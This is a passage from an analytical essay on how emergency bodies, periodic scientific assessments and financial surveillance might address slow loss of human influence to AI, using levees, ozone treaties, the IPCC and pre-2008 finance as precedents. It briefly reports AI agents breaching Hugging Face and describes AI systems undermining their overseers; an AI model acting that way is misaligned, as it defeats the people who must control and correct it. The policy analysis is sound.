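More building does not prove that anyone made a mistake, though, because a levee makes land safer and some of the new residents may have been justifiably reassured. *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, the Ding team's account of its study, acknowledges that urban growth is not the same as risk. A levee's effect on risk can also vary within one town. UC Davis' *Behind the Levee* describes a levee district on the Mississippi where levees prevented $51 million of flood damage a year but raised the risk of damage for a third of the homes behind them.

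Finding false reassurance requires asking residents what they believe. Ludy and Kondolf (2012), in *Flood risk perception in lands "protected" by 100-year levees*, sent questionnaires to 500 households in a new subdivision in Stockton, California, parts of which lie more than a metre below sea level. Its levee protects against floods up to a size that has a 1% chance of occurring in any year. The chance of at least one larger flood during a 30-year mortgage is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. Yet 65% of the 114 households that gave usable answers rated their risk as low or nonexistent. Most thought a flood was about as likely as a house fire, which has a chance of about 4% over the same period. About 70% of respondents had a university degree, so poor education does not explain the result.

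The survey is weaker evidence for the levee effect than it first appears. Only 23% of households responded, and Ludy and Kondolf did not survey a similar neighbourhood without a levee. 39% of respondents were confident or very confident that the levee would protect them, so at least a quarter of the sample rated their risk as low without much confidence in the levee. Ludy and Kondolf also cite a Swiss survey in which people in areas with a 1% annual flood risk thought their risk was low. Some of the Californians may therefore have rated their risk as low because they neglected it, rather than because the levee reassured them.

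Under the rules of the American flood insurance programme, land behind such a levee is officially outside the flood plain, so owners there do not have to buy flood insurance or raise their houses, and nobody has to tell buyers about the remaining risk. An emergency body could have the same effect if a government listed "AI loss of control" among the body's responsibilities and treated the question as settled. Officials could then overlook the risk just by following that classification, even if they did not feel reassured.

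There is also some evidence on deaths. *The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality* (Ferdous, Di Baldassarre and colleagues, 2020) compares two rural areas and two towns with different levels of flood protection along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh. Population density had grown faster where protection was stronger. In the 2017 flood, the protected rural area had 3 deaths per 100,000 people and the unprotected one had 1. The better-protected town had 2 per 100,000 and the other had 1. Ferdous and colleagues suggest that complacency may have contributed, but they urge caution. They are right to, because the rates and reported populations imply only about nine deaths across all four places, so a single accident could have changed the result.

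The comparison with levees is also weaker because a levee stops smaller floods but not larger ones, and people can easily mistake protection from one flood for protection from another. A hotline is meant for emergencies such as an AI cyberattack, which has little in common with a gradual loss such as a university closing its course for caseworkers. People would mistake a hotline for protection against both only if they already thought of "AI risk" as a single thing.

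### Compensation, single actions and plans on paper

Risk compensation is the tendency to behave less carefully when something makes an activity safer. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to compulsory safety devices by driving more dangerously, cancelling out the lives saved. Later research on seat belts mostly found a much smaller effect or none, and belts clearly save lives. Home testing for HIV raises a similar concern, because a false negative could reassure someone who is infected. *A Review of the Evidence of Harm from Self-Tests* found that under a third of the 49 articles it examined on HIV self-testing mentioned false negatives, and that none had evidence of harm from them, perhaps partly because few researchers looked for it.

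The psychologist Elke Weber described a "single-action bias", in which people who have taken one step against a threat feel less worried and do not take another. In her best-known example, farmers in the American Midwest who believed the climate was changing tended to adapt their farming, change how they priced their crops or support government action, but rarely did more than one of these. A minister who has signed a hotline agreement might feel the same relief. But some of the farmers may have needed only one measure, and a ministry has many people in it, including some whose job is to propose further measures.

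The political scientist Murray Edelman argued in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964) that a law or agency can satisfy the public as a symbol while organised interests keep the material benefits. People who had demanded action stop once they see a signing ceremony. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke made a related argument about disaster plans. He called some of them "fantasy documents" because organisations had written them for disasters that nobody knew how to manage, such as a huge oil spill in open water or a nuclear war. These plans helped persuade outsiders that the organisations were in control. The oil industry had such a plan for Alaska before the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground.

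Applied to AI, Edelman's account suggests that a company asked about society's dependence on its models could change the subject by pointing to the incident channel. Its executives might know that the answer was irrelevant, but a hurried journalist might accept it. Such evasion seems more likely than a change in public mood to measurably affect policy, since it requires only a few people with a motive. But Edelman and Clarke worked from cases, which show how symbols can be useful to those in charge but not how much vigilance there would have been without the symbols. Officials can also reassure themselves, as many did about financial stability before 2008.

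### Experiments on solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. Critics fear that people who hear about it will lose interest in cutting emissions, and researchers can test this by telling some people about it and not others.

*Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, 2024) reports one of the more careful tests, with 2,284 American participants. Everyone read three short texts on current topics, to hide the study's purpose. For 910 participants, one of the texts explained climate change and solar geoengineering, including its risks. Another 678 read about climate change and conventional ways of cutting emissions, and 696 read nothing about the climate. Participants earned up to 30 pence by answering questions about the texts, and could then give the money to a climate charity, give it to another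 charity or keep it. They could also click on a climate petition. Finally, they rated their support for a carbon tax and their intention to reduce their own emissions.

Reading about geoengineering had no significant effect on any of these measures:

| Measure | No climate text | Conventional climate text | Geoengineering text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave to the climate charity | 14.8% | 14.3% | 15.4% |
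| Clicked on the climate petition | 15.8% | 16.2% | 15.3% |
| Support for a carbon tax (1–5) | 3.80 | 3.81 | 3.71 |
| Intention to cut emissions (1–5) | 3.29 | 3.45 | 3.25 |

A study can fail to find an effect because it is too small, so Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo also tested how large an effect they could rule out. For the charity, they ruled out a change of 5 percentage points or more. That is a wide limit, because only about 15% gave and 5 points is a third of that. The regression is more informative, since it puts the effect at a rise of 0.6 points with a standard error of 1.7, which makes a fall of more than about 3 points unlikely.

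Earlier experiments had mixed results. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo cite one in which reading about geoengineering reduced support for cutting emissions, though the effect varied with how the text described the technology. In two others it increased support for a carbon tax or willingness to pay for emission cuts, and in another it had no effect on willingness to pay taxes. People may conclude that the problem is serious when they learn that scientists are considering something so drastic. They could draw the same conclusion about AI from a hotline between rival powers.

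In a climate-disaster game, participants who played citizens did not reduce their efforts when geoengineering was available, although those who played policymakers somewhat expected them to. Real officials may likewise overestimate how easily the public becomes complacent.

These results are evidence against the simple idea that people relax whenever they hear of a backup. The evidence should be even stronger for a hotline, because geoengineering might actually reduce warming, whereas someone who understands what a hotline does would see that it offers no protection against gradual disempowerment. But an online experiment lasts minutes and tests private individuals, so it cannot show what happens in a ministry that has had an AI emergency office for ten years.

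### Policy myopia

Emergencies might also draw attention away from slow problems without reassuring anybody. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, by Subramanyam Sahoo, presents this as the main cause of disempowerment. In his scenario, AI systems that decide which information gets attention make vivid, short-term problems look more urgent than structural ones. Governments move money and analysts to the latest crisis until they have no one left who can think about prevention. They then delegate more to AI, and the values in those systems become fixed because nobody can revise them.

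This is a speculative scenario set around 2049, not a measurement. Its central equation describes C, an institution's capacity to contest and change what AI systems recommend:

C(t+1) = C(t) × (1 − δD(t) − αu(t))

D is the share of decisions the institution delegates to AI, δ is the rate at which delegation erodes capacity, and α is the loss from disuse, which applies when the capacity sits idle (u = 1). Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09, drawing on research into outsourcing, privatised prisons and fading skills. At these values, an institution that delegated everything would lose 17% of its remaining capacity each year and keep about 6% after fifteen years.

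Sahoo reports that capacity falls below the point of no return in 15 to 20 years with these values, and in anything from 8 to 50 years with others. He finds it reassuring that the endpoint is always the same. But capacity, C, can only fall or stay the same in his equation, so an institution can never rebuild it by hiring or training people. The decline is therefore an assumption of the model, and changing the rates only changes how long it takes. The equation also cannot produce the recovery he reports under his full set of reforms.

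More basically, his one check against real data could not confirm his account of what AI systems would do, because it uses American federal spending from 2007 to 2024, and AI systems were not allocating that budget for most of the period. He classifies the spending as either prevention or crisis response, and finds that prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024. He describes the first figure as about 86% of federal spending, but the government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007, so $150 billion would be closer to 5%. Perhaps he meant a share of the two categories he had selected.

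The mechanism remains plausible on a smaller scale. Ministries commonly halt long-term projects because the staff are needed elsewhere. An emergency body could worsen this problem by recruiting the few officials who understand AI, or ease it by providing a permanent crisis team so that other analysts can continue their work during an emergency.

Sahoo's idea of "legitimacy laundering" is closer to false reassurance. A government might create a public register where citizens can challenge AI decisions. People might then accept further delegation to AI because the register exists, without noticing that hardly any challenges succeed. This would be easy to check if the register recorded the outcome of each challenge.

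### Evidence from AI, and a better test

The closest evidence from AI is about the effects of discussing catastrophe. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Hoes and Gilardi that people who read about existential risk from AI became more concerned about catastrophes but no less concerned about current harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) similarly concludes that attention to immediate harms in public debate has not fallen, and has sometimes grown alongside talk of existential risk. Concern about one danger from AI does not seem to reduce concern about another.

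Neither finding concerns an institution. Current harms, such as those from a biased hiring system, also have victims who can complain, so gradual disempowerment may lose attention more easily than they do. Hoes and Gilardi's result does not show what happens to funding and regulators' priorities, where an emergency body would probably have most of its effect. The claim that such bodies cause complacency about AI therefore rests mainly on analogy.

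A better test would begin with an experiment like Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo's. Every participant would read the same balanced account of sudden AI accidents and gradual disempowerment. One group would read nothing more, another would also read about the US–China channel, and a third would read about the channel and what it does not cover. Researchers would then ask participants what the channel covers and let them give real money to a group working on gradual disempowerment.

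If people who read about the channel donated less and also thought it covered gradual disempowerment, that would be good evidence of false reassurance. If they donated less but understood its coverage, the cause would be something else, such as a feeling that AI had received enough attention. If 15% of people normally donated, detecting a fall to 12% with 80% power at 5% significance would take about 2,000 participants per group. Nobody could recruit that many senior officials, but researchers could run a smaller study in which legislative staff divide an imaginary research budget.

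The experiment would show whether a description of the channel misleads people. To learn whether the channel changes what governments do, researchers would have to track budgets, staff and parliamentary questions on slow AI risks in countries that join emergency bodies at different times, and compare them with those in countries that have not joined. Georgic and Klaiber's study of levees used similar reasoning. The comparison would be harder with governments, because those that join may already be more worried about AI, and their spending on slow risks might rise for that reason alone.

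### Saying what a body does not cover

If the problem is that people are mistaken about what an emergency body covers, the easiest remedy is to publish a statement of what the body does not do. The US and China could state that their channel receives reports of AI incidents but does not monitor whether governments or economies can still function without AI. Publishing this would also serve the governments' own interests, because it would protect the channel's staff from blame for failures outside their job.

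The bowel-cancer patients' experience suggests that a scope statement may not help much, since they had received a disclaimer and it made less impression on them than the good news. The statement would probably work better at the top of every press release and annual report than on the last page of the founding agreement.

A boundary can also suggest that everything beyond it is safe. Sanchez, Lawrimore and colleagues (2024), in *The safe development paradox of the United States regulatory floodplain*, found that 24% of developed land in the counties they studied lies outside the officially mapped flood plain but within 250 metres of it. Development covers 15% of the land in that strip, compared with 6% inside the flood plain and 4% more than two kilometres away. Builders may have treated the mapped line as the edge of the danger, or the pattern may reflect the fact that towns have long grown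 up near rivers. From 2001 to 2019, developed land increased by a similar 17–20% in every zone outside the line, so the map may not have drawn development towards it.

An emergency body's scope statement should therefore list the risks the body does not cover and the office responsible for each. If no office is responsible for gradual disempowerment, the statement should include that fact. An acknowledged gap is awkward for a government and gives legislators something specific to ask about.

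Information alone may still be too weak. Ding and colleagues found that the levee effect shrank and then reversed from the late 1970s, which they attribute to laws that restrained building on flood plains. They infer this from the timing, but the explanation is plausible because such laws restrict even people who never read the warning. The equivalent for AI would be to require governments that join an emergency body to keep some staff who could run essential services by hand, and to fund work on slow risks from a budget that crisis managers could not draw on. Sahoo proposes protected budgets of this kind, which only a supermajority could change. His model gives little reason to believe his timetable, but the proposal does not depend on it.

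## Periodic scientific assessment of slow global harms

A periodic assessment is an expert review published on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything has happened. It suits gradual disempowerment better than a hotline does, because nobody has to report an incident before the experts start work. Governments have relied on two large periodic assessments since about 1990, one for the ozone layer and one for the climate. The ozone assessments informed binding cuts that nearly ended production of the most damaging chemicals. The climate assessments helped persuade almost every government that the problem is real, yet global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% above their 1990 level.

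### The ozone panels and the adjustment procedure

Ozone high in the atmosphere blocks ultraviolet radiation that would otherwise cause more skin cancer and damage crops. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, could destroy this ozone. Governments signed a framework treaty in Vienna in 1985 and agreed on limits on CFCs in the Montreal Protocol two years later.

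The Montreal Protocol Assessment Panels' *Synthesis of the Reports of the Assessment Panels of the Montreal Protocol* quotes Article 6 of the Protocol, which requires governments to assess their control measures at least every four years, starting in 1990, using the available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. UNEP, the UN's environment programme, lists three expert panels that supply this information. The Scientific Assessment Panel studies the ozone layer, the Environmental Effects Assessment Panel studies how extra ultraviolet radiation affects people and ecosystems, and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel works out which substitutes exist and what they cost. Since UNEP's *Decision IV/13*, the technology panel has also reported every year. Governments have asked all three panels to flag important developments between the main reports. The next main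 reports are due by the end of 2026.

Article 2, paragraph 9 of the Montreal Protocol lets governments act on a scientific assessment without negotiating a new treaty. They can adjust the limits on any chemical that the Protocol already controls. Governments receive a proposal at least six months before the meeting and try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt it by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The new limit binds every party, including any that voted against it, about six months after the official notice, without ratification.

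The original treaty only required countries to halve their use of CFCs by the late 1990s. In London in 1990, soon after the first assessments, governments replaced this with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the date for rich countries forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. According to a United Nations handbook on the Protocol, both meetings used the adjustment procedure.

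The shortcut does not cover chemicals outside the treaty. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many CFCs, do not damage the ozone layer but warm the climate. One of them, a by-product of making another chemical, lasts 228 years in the air, as Du Toit (2023) notes in *Strengthening the global regulation of hydrofluorocarbons under the Montreal Protocol*. Governments needed the Kigali Amendment to limit HFCs, and it binds only the countries that ratify it.

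### How scientists caught the CFC-11 emissions

CFC-11 was a common ingredient of insulating foam. The Protocol had banned its production everywhere by 2010, and governments had reported almost none since 2006. Old foam still leaked the gas, but those leaks should have declined over time.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, checked the official account against measurements of the air. Natural processes remove about 2% of the gas each year, Montzka told the Associated Press (2018), so if the atmosphere holds 100 units and loses only 1 in a year, somebody has emitted 1 unit. The amount of CFC-11 fell steadily from 2002 to 2012, after which the decline slowed by about half. Montzka and colleagues calculated from this that emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, an increase of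 about 25%.

Montzka and colleagues also had to consider innocent explanations. Changes in high-altitude air circulation can alter how much CFC-11 scientists measure near the ground. A more detailed model suggested that this could make the true increase in emissions as much as 50% smaller, but it still showed an increase. The difference in concentrations between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, as it would if someone in the north were emitting more. Since the rise did not seem to come from old foam either, they concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 and not reporting it.

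Matthew Rigby, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Bristol, and his co-workers then looked for the source of the emissions by comparing monitoring stations around the world, in a study published in 2019. According to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*, stations outside Asia gave readings consistent with falling regional emissions, while those at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan recorded growing spikes as polluted air passed over. The researchers explain in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* that they used weather data to simulate the path of each plume. The simulations pointed mainly to Shandong and Hebei provinces. Eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, which accounted for 40–60% of the global increase.

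Air samples could not identify the industry responsible, but a campaign group's investigators had already done so. After the 2018 paper came out, they visited Chinese foam makers and documented widespread illegal use of CFC-11, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*. Chinese authorities found and closed some illegal factories. By 2019 emissions were substantially lower, both in eastern China and worldwide, and the extra gas had not been enough to delay the ozone layer's recovery much. Publication very likely contributed to the fall, although nobody can prove it.

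This is probably the best case for ongoing measurement of a slow problem. Scientists discovered the increase because they had kept measuring the air for decades, not because assessments were scheduled every four years. An assessment that relied on government reports would have found nothing wrong. Even with continuous measurement, the first paper appeared more than five years after the increase began.

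Finding the factories also took some luck, because two good monitoring stations happened to be downwind. The Conversation (2019) noted that the case had exposed gaps in the networks that detect regional emissions, so the same factories might have been much harder to find in a less closely monitored part of the world. Governments later adopted a decision on better monitoring, listed by UNEP as Decision XXXIII/4.

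Gradual disempowerment produces nothing like the gas, which a Korean station could detect from across the sea. When a ministry loses the last official who can draft tax law, outsiders can find out only with the ministry's cooperation or from some indirect sign that the ministry cannot easily control.

### How the IPCC works

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which UNEP and the World Meteorological Organization set up in 1988, assesses published research and does none of its own. Its authors are mostly unpaid scientists. One working group covers the physical science, another covers impacts and adaptation, and a third covers ways to reduce emissions. Each produces a long report, and a synthesis report then combines the three. The sixth assessment cycle ran from 2015 to 2023.

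Experts comment on the first draft, and both experts and governments comment on the second. Government delegates then meet the lead authors to approve the summary for policymakers, the part that ministers and journalists are most likely to read. The delegates must reach consensus on every sentence, but the authors can reject any wording that contradicts the underlying chapters. Governments accept those chapters as a whole, without editing each line.

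This is slow and tiring, but a government that has approved every sentence of a summary can hardly dismiss it later as the opinion of foreign academics. Tony Oweke argues in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) that a scientific panel needs both credibility with scientists and legitimacy with governments to keep its authority.

The drawback is that governments can remove statements about themselves. In 2014 they cut figures from the third working group's summary showing how emissions had grown in different groups of countries. The material stayed in the full report, where few people would see it. Robert Stavins, one of the lead authors, complained that the document had become a summary by policymakers rather than for them. A report on how far each state still depended on its citizens would presumably meet even more resistance.

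### Whether the IPCC is too slow and too cautious

Critics complain that IPCC reports are out of date when they appear, because authors must stop adding new studies months before approval. The next full report may then be seven years away. The panel can partly make up for this with special reports. After the Paris climate conference of December 2015, governments asked for one on 1.5°C of warming and had it by October 2018.

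The more serious criticism of these assessments is that their wording is too cautious. In 2007 the IPCC projected that sea levels would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. This range excluded any future acceleration in the flow of ice sheets into the sea, because the IPCC did not think it understood the effect well enough to estimate it. Its next report, in 2013, included some of this effect and projected a rise of 26 to 82 centimetres for a similar period. The historian Naomi Oreskes and her co-authors have argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama" because they fear the reaction to an exaggeration more than the reaction to an understatement.

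Defenders can answer that the 2007 report openly stated what the range left out, so careful readers were warned. The IPCC has also overstated risks. The same cycle's report on impacts said that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to vanish by 2035. This was badly wrong, and the IPCC withdrew the claim in 2010, but opponents of climate policy used it against the panel for years. After such an error, it is reasonable for authors to want strong evidence before they alarm anyone.

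For gradual disempowerment, the caution of scientific assessments would probably do more harm than their slowness. A transition as fast as the one Christiano considers possible might be over before the second report, but a process that takes thirty years would leave time for four or five. However, much of the argument that disempowerment will occur is a forecast about how separate trends will combine, and experts who require consensus tend to leave out what they cannot quantify. They might accurately report in each cycle that the evidence was insufficient, and ministers could take this to mean that the risk was low.

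### Why ozone assessments led to binding cuts

The Montreal Protocol has ended almost all production of the chemicals it set out to eliminate, and the ozone layer over most of the world should return to its 1980 condition by about 2040. The phase-out should also avoid roughly 0.5–1°C of global warming by 2050, because many of the chemicals are powerful greenhouse gases. Climate treaties have not had similar success. The ozone problem was much easier, so the difference in results does not show that ozone scientists wrote better reports.

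A few dozen chemical companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, made about a quarter. Substitutes existed or were nearly ready, and the same companies could hope to sell them. Replacing CFCs also cost little enough that richer countries could afford to set up a fund in 1990 to help poorer ones do it. Fossil fuels, by contrast, supplied most of the energy in every large economy, and a coal company could not expect to earn the same profits from wind.

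Governments could also state the goal in tonnes of a few chemicals, and scientists could check progress independently by measuring the atmosphere. Carbon dioxide can be measured too, but forests, oceans and soils exchange so much of it with the air that a change is harder to attribute to one country.

The ozone assessments also informed decisions about the treaty's controls. IISD, a think tank that reports on environmental negotiations, describes the ozone panels as providing "the foundation for negotiations". Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol sets out when governments must review the controls, and the adjustment procedure lets them change those controls at the next meeting. In contrast, the IPCC is outside the climate treaties. Under the Paris Agreement, governments take stock of progress every five years, partly on the basis of IPCC reports, and each then decides its own pledges.

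Finally, there was a shock in May 1985, when scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone levels in the southern spring had fallen by more than a third above their station at Halley Bay. They could detect the drop because the station had taken the same measurements since the 1950s. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software had flagged them as possible errors. The "ozone hole" was easy to picture, and many people connected it with skin cancer.

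Historians disagree about how much the ozone hole influenced the 1987 treaty, since negotiators signed it before scientists had firmly established that CFCs were the cause. The hole seems to have mattered more when governments later tightened the treaty's limits. In March 1988 an international group of scientists confirmed that ozone was also declining over populated areas, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The treaty already had a procedure for adjusting its limits when governments became willing to use it, though cheap substitutes might have led to most of the same cuts without it.

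On these points, gradual disempowerment is closer to climate change. As with CFCs, few companies supply advanced AI. American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). But the loss of human influence would come from the millions of firms and ministries that use those models. The obvious substitute for a model is a human employee, and buyers often choose the model to avoid the cost of an employee. There is no agreed measure to reduce, and no treaty has limits that governments could adjust.

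### The International AI Safety Report

AI now has two international assessments. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, commissioned the first, the *International AI Safety Report*. Its first edition came out in January 2025, and a shorter update followed in October. The second full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, came out in February 2026.

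The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired both editions. For the second, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of an advisory panel, and more than 100 experts contributed. The experts had full discretion over the content, so governments could not strike out sentences as they can at the IPCC. The disadvantage is that no government has committed itself to the findings.

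The 2025 edition distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine the people overseeing them, from a passive kind, in which people stop overseeing systems they trust or can no longer follow. The passive kind is close to gradual disempowerment. The 2026 edition describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. In a separate section on human autonomy, it discusses early evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking and lead people to accept a system's answers without enough scrutiny.

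Both subjects belong in such a report, but neither covers gradual disempowerment. A country could have obedient AI systems and citizens who think clearly, but its government might no longer need those citizens.

### The UN's scientific panel

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Assembly appointed its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. The Panel publishes annual reports and, between them, thematic briefs on urgent issues. Its findings are not subject to UN review or approval, according to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The Panel released a preliminary report in July 2026, and the United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive one in 2027. The next annual report should inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027, according to beSpacific's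 *UN* (2026).

The preliminary report contains many parts of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. It mentions a full-automation scenario in which output rises about tenfold while real wages fall sharply, and labour's share of income drops from around 60% towards zero once AI does more than about 80% of tasks. It raises the question of what would happen to states that tax wages if income shifted to capital. It also warns that concentrated AI could enable "authoritarian capture", and that people are gradually losing their collective ability to tell truth from falsehood.

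The Panel lists these points under separate headings, however, and does not examine whether the trends reinforce one another. Its list of evidence gaps acknowledges part of the difficulty, saying that scientists do not understand well how individual people's dealings with AI add up to changes in society, and that the existing evidence provides snapshots "but not the cumulative trajectory". This may be the most important sentence in the report for anyone worried about a slow loss of control, because they need to know the trajectory.

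The Panel's first thematic brief, in September 2026, uses "loss of control" in a narrower sense, for cases where people have no dependable way to steer, restrict or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. A ministry that could switch off its benefits model only by leaving two million people without payments would be a borderline case at best.

That brief was about the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) question why the Panel chose this case and object that the brief treats a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a technical problem with the model. The choice was understandable, since world leaders were about to meet with the incident on their minds. But it shows that a body with a fixed schedule can still choose what to study first in response to events. The Panel's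 proposed topics for later briefs include child safety, the environment, courts and financial markets. In a brief on courts, the Panel could at least examine whether judges still understand the decisions they sign.

Panel members are also wary of alarm. In The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026), Bengio separates what scientists know about AI risks from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", on which experts still disagree. This is good scientific practice, but most of the case for gradual disempowerment is extrapolation. The Panel recognises that waiting is dangerous because conclusive evidence may arrive too late to act on.

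### What neither AI assessment can do

Neither body has an independent source of data comparable to the air stations. The Panel says that government experts mostly receive the safety-test results that developers choose to share. It also wants national statistical offices to have better access to developers' data so they can measure how AI affects jobs and wages. However, it cannot order a company or a ministry to hand anything over.

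Both also inform governments without telling them what to do, and neither has an equivalent of the adjustment procedure that would allow its findings to lead to tighter limits. The Panel's mandate excludes military AI, so it cannot study whether generals still make their own decisions.

dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that 22 countries declared in September 2026 that AI must remain under human direction and control. It also reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres noted a call to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". Such an institution could act before anyone was harmed, which would be better than waiting for an incident. But capability thresholds measure what AI can do, and a society could lose influence over decades by giving more of its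 work to models that never crossed another threshold.

Without a new mandate, the Panel could start building the missing record of how human influence changes over time. It could ask the same few questions about that influence in every annual report and publish the answers in the same form, even when they were unremarkable. Halley Bay's ozone readings were unremarkable for almost twenty years before they showed the loss of ozone over Antarctica. If the Panel did this, readers in 2035 would have eight or nine years of results to compare.

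## Financial surveillance before 2008 as a precedent

Before the 2008 financial crisis, households and banks, especially in the United States and Britain, borrowed heavily against assets whose prices kept rising. Growth was steady, inflation was low and few borrowers defaulted, so finance ministries would have had almost nothing to report to each other over a hotline before 2007. American house prices peaked in 2006, and by mid-2007 some mortgage lenders and hedge funds were failing. The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, and the crisis spread around the world.

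Financial surveillance before 2008 is a closer precedent for gradual disempowerment than ozone monitoring, because financial officials' indicators mostly improved as the danger grew, while ozone measurements got worse. The governments and banks being monitored were also benefiting from the build-up of risk and had little wish to stop it.

Several international bodies had the job of noticing such dangers. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), best known for lending to governments in trouble, also examines its members' economies, usually every year, and publishes the *World Economic Outlook* and the *Global Financial Stability Report* twice a year. In 1999, after the Asian financial crisis, the G7 countries set up the Financial Stability Forum, in which finance ministries, central banks and regulators shared information. Both bodies were supposed to look beyond single banks to risks facing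 the whole financial system, a task now called macroprudential surveillance.

### The people who warned

Some of the earliest warnings came from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. Borio and Lowe (2002) argued in *Asset prices, financial and monetary stability* that dangerous booms can develop while inflation is low. If people trust a central bank to keep prices stable, strong demand may push up borrowing and asset prices before it pushes up consumer prices. The central bank then sees no reason to raise interest rates. In Japan, consumer prices hardly rose from 1986 to 1988, but share prices nearly tripled between the end of 1985 and mid-1989, shortly before a long slump.

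Borio and Lowe tested whether unusually high credit gives warning of a banking crisis, using 34 countries and 38 crises between 1970 and 1999. An alarm that went off when credit was 4 percentage points of GDP above its trend caught 79% of crises at a one-year horizon, and it was false about 18% of the time. Also requiring share prices to be 40% above trend cut false alarms to under 5% but reduced the share of crises caught to 42%. They counted an alarm in the year of the crisis as a success, although it might come too late for anyone to act. They called the work preliminary and advised against relying on the exact thresholds.

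Borio and White (2004) improved on these results in *Whither monetary and financial stability?*, a paper they had presented in August 2003 at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's annual conference for central bankers in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. In a sample of 20 countries with 15 episodes of banking distress, credit and share prices together signalled almost three-quarters of the episodes three to five years ahead, with false alarms only 1% of the time. These figures probably overstate the method's accuracy, because Borio and White calculated each trend from data available at the time but chose the thresholds knowing which crises had happened. Even so, central bankers had published evidence of what to look for four years before the financial crisis began.

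Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, relied more on reasoning about incentives. In *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?*, Rajan (2005) argued that new financial products could, under some conditions, leave economies more exposed to turmoil from the financial sector. The managers who used these products had reasons to take too much risk. He warned that a loss of confidence could freeze the market in which banks lend to each other, which happened two years later. He thought such a crisis was unlikely but would be very costly.

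Rajan gave this warning at Jackson Hole too, at a conference in honour of Alan Greenspan, the outgoing chairman of the Federal Reserve. Kohn (2005), in *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper*, replied by defending what he called the "Greenspan doctrine", the view that private interest and technological change could be trusted to make the economy better off. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, called Rajan's premise slightly Luddite. Their position was reasonable on the evidence of the time. Even Borio and White had found considerable truth in the orthodox view that derivatives spread risk to those better able to bear it. The two sides disagreed about whether the calm of the previous decade was evidence of safety.

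### What the IMF and the Forum published

The IMF's flagship reports mostly treated the calm as good news. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011) collects their headline messages from 2004 to 2007. In April 2004, the *World Economic Outlook* described prospects as "among the rosiest" in a decade. It described an "extraordinary purple patch" in April 2006, and in April 2007 it said that risks to the world economy had declined over the previous six months.

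The *Global Financial Stability Report* mentioned many of the dangers, including complacent investors and complex products that might become impossible to sell in a panic. But it described them in general terms, without estimating how large the losses could be, and usually added that the system was sound. A finance minister who read only the summary would have worried mainly about a sudden fall in the dollar. This was the IMF's chief concern throughout the period, but when the crisis came, investors bought dollars for safety.

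The IMF advised cautious countries to become more like the risky ones. Its staff told Germany that its banks were not profitable or innovative enough by international standards, and noted that conservative Canadian banks earned less than American ones. The IMF also wanted such countries to relax some rules that later helped protect them. An international review of AI could make the same mistake if it ranked governments by how efficiently they used AI, because a country that had kept its human caseworkers would appear to be falling behind.

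The Financial Stability Forum published much less. In May 2007 it updated an earlier report on hedge funds, urging regulators to make sure banks managed their exposure to these funds carefully. This was sensible, since a hedge fund had nearly brought down several banks' trading businesses in 1998. But the Forum had prepared for a danger its members already recognised, and the worst losses in 2007 came from mortgage securities that banks held themselves or had placed in vehicles off their balance sheets.

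### Why risk looked lowest as it grew

Financial risk is usually measured from recent experience, and a credit boom makes recent experience look good. Suppose a family can no longer afford its mortgage, but its house has risen in value by 20% since it was bought. The family can sell at a profit or borrow more against the house, so the lender records no default. Lenders see low default rates and offer easier loans, which push prices up further. The default rate is accurate, but it stays low only while the boom continues.

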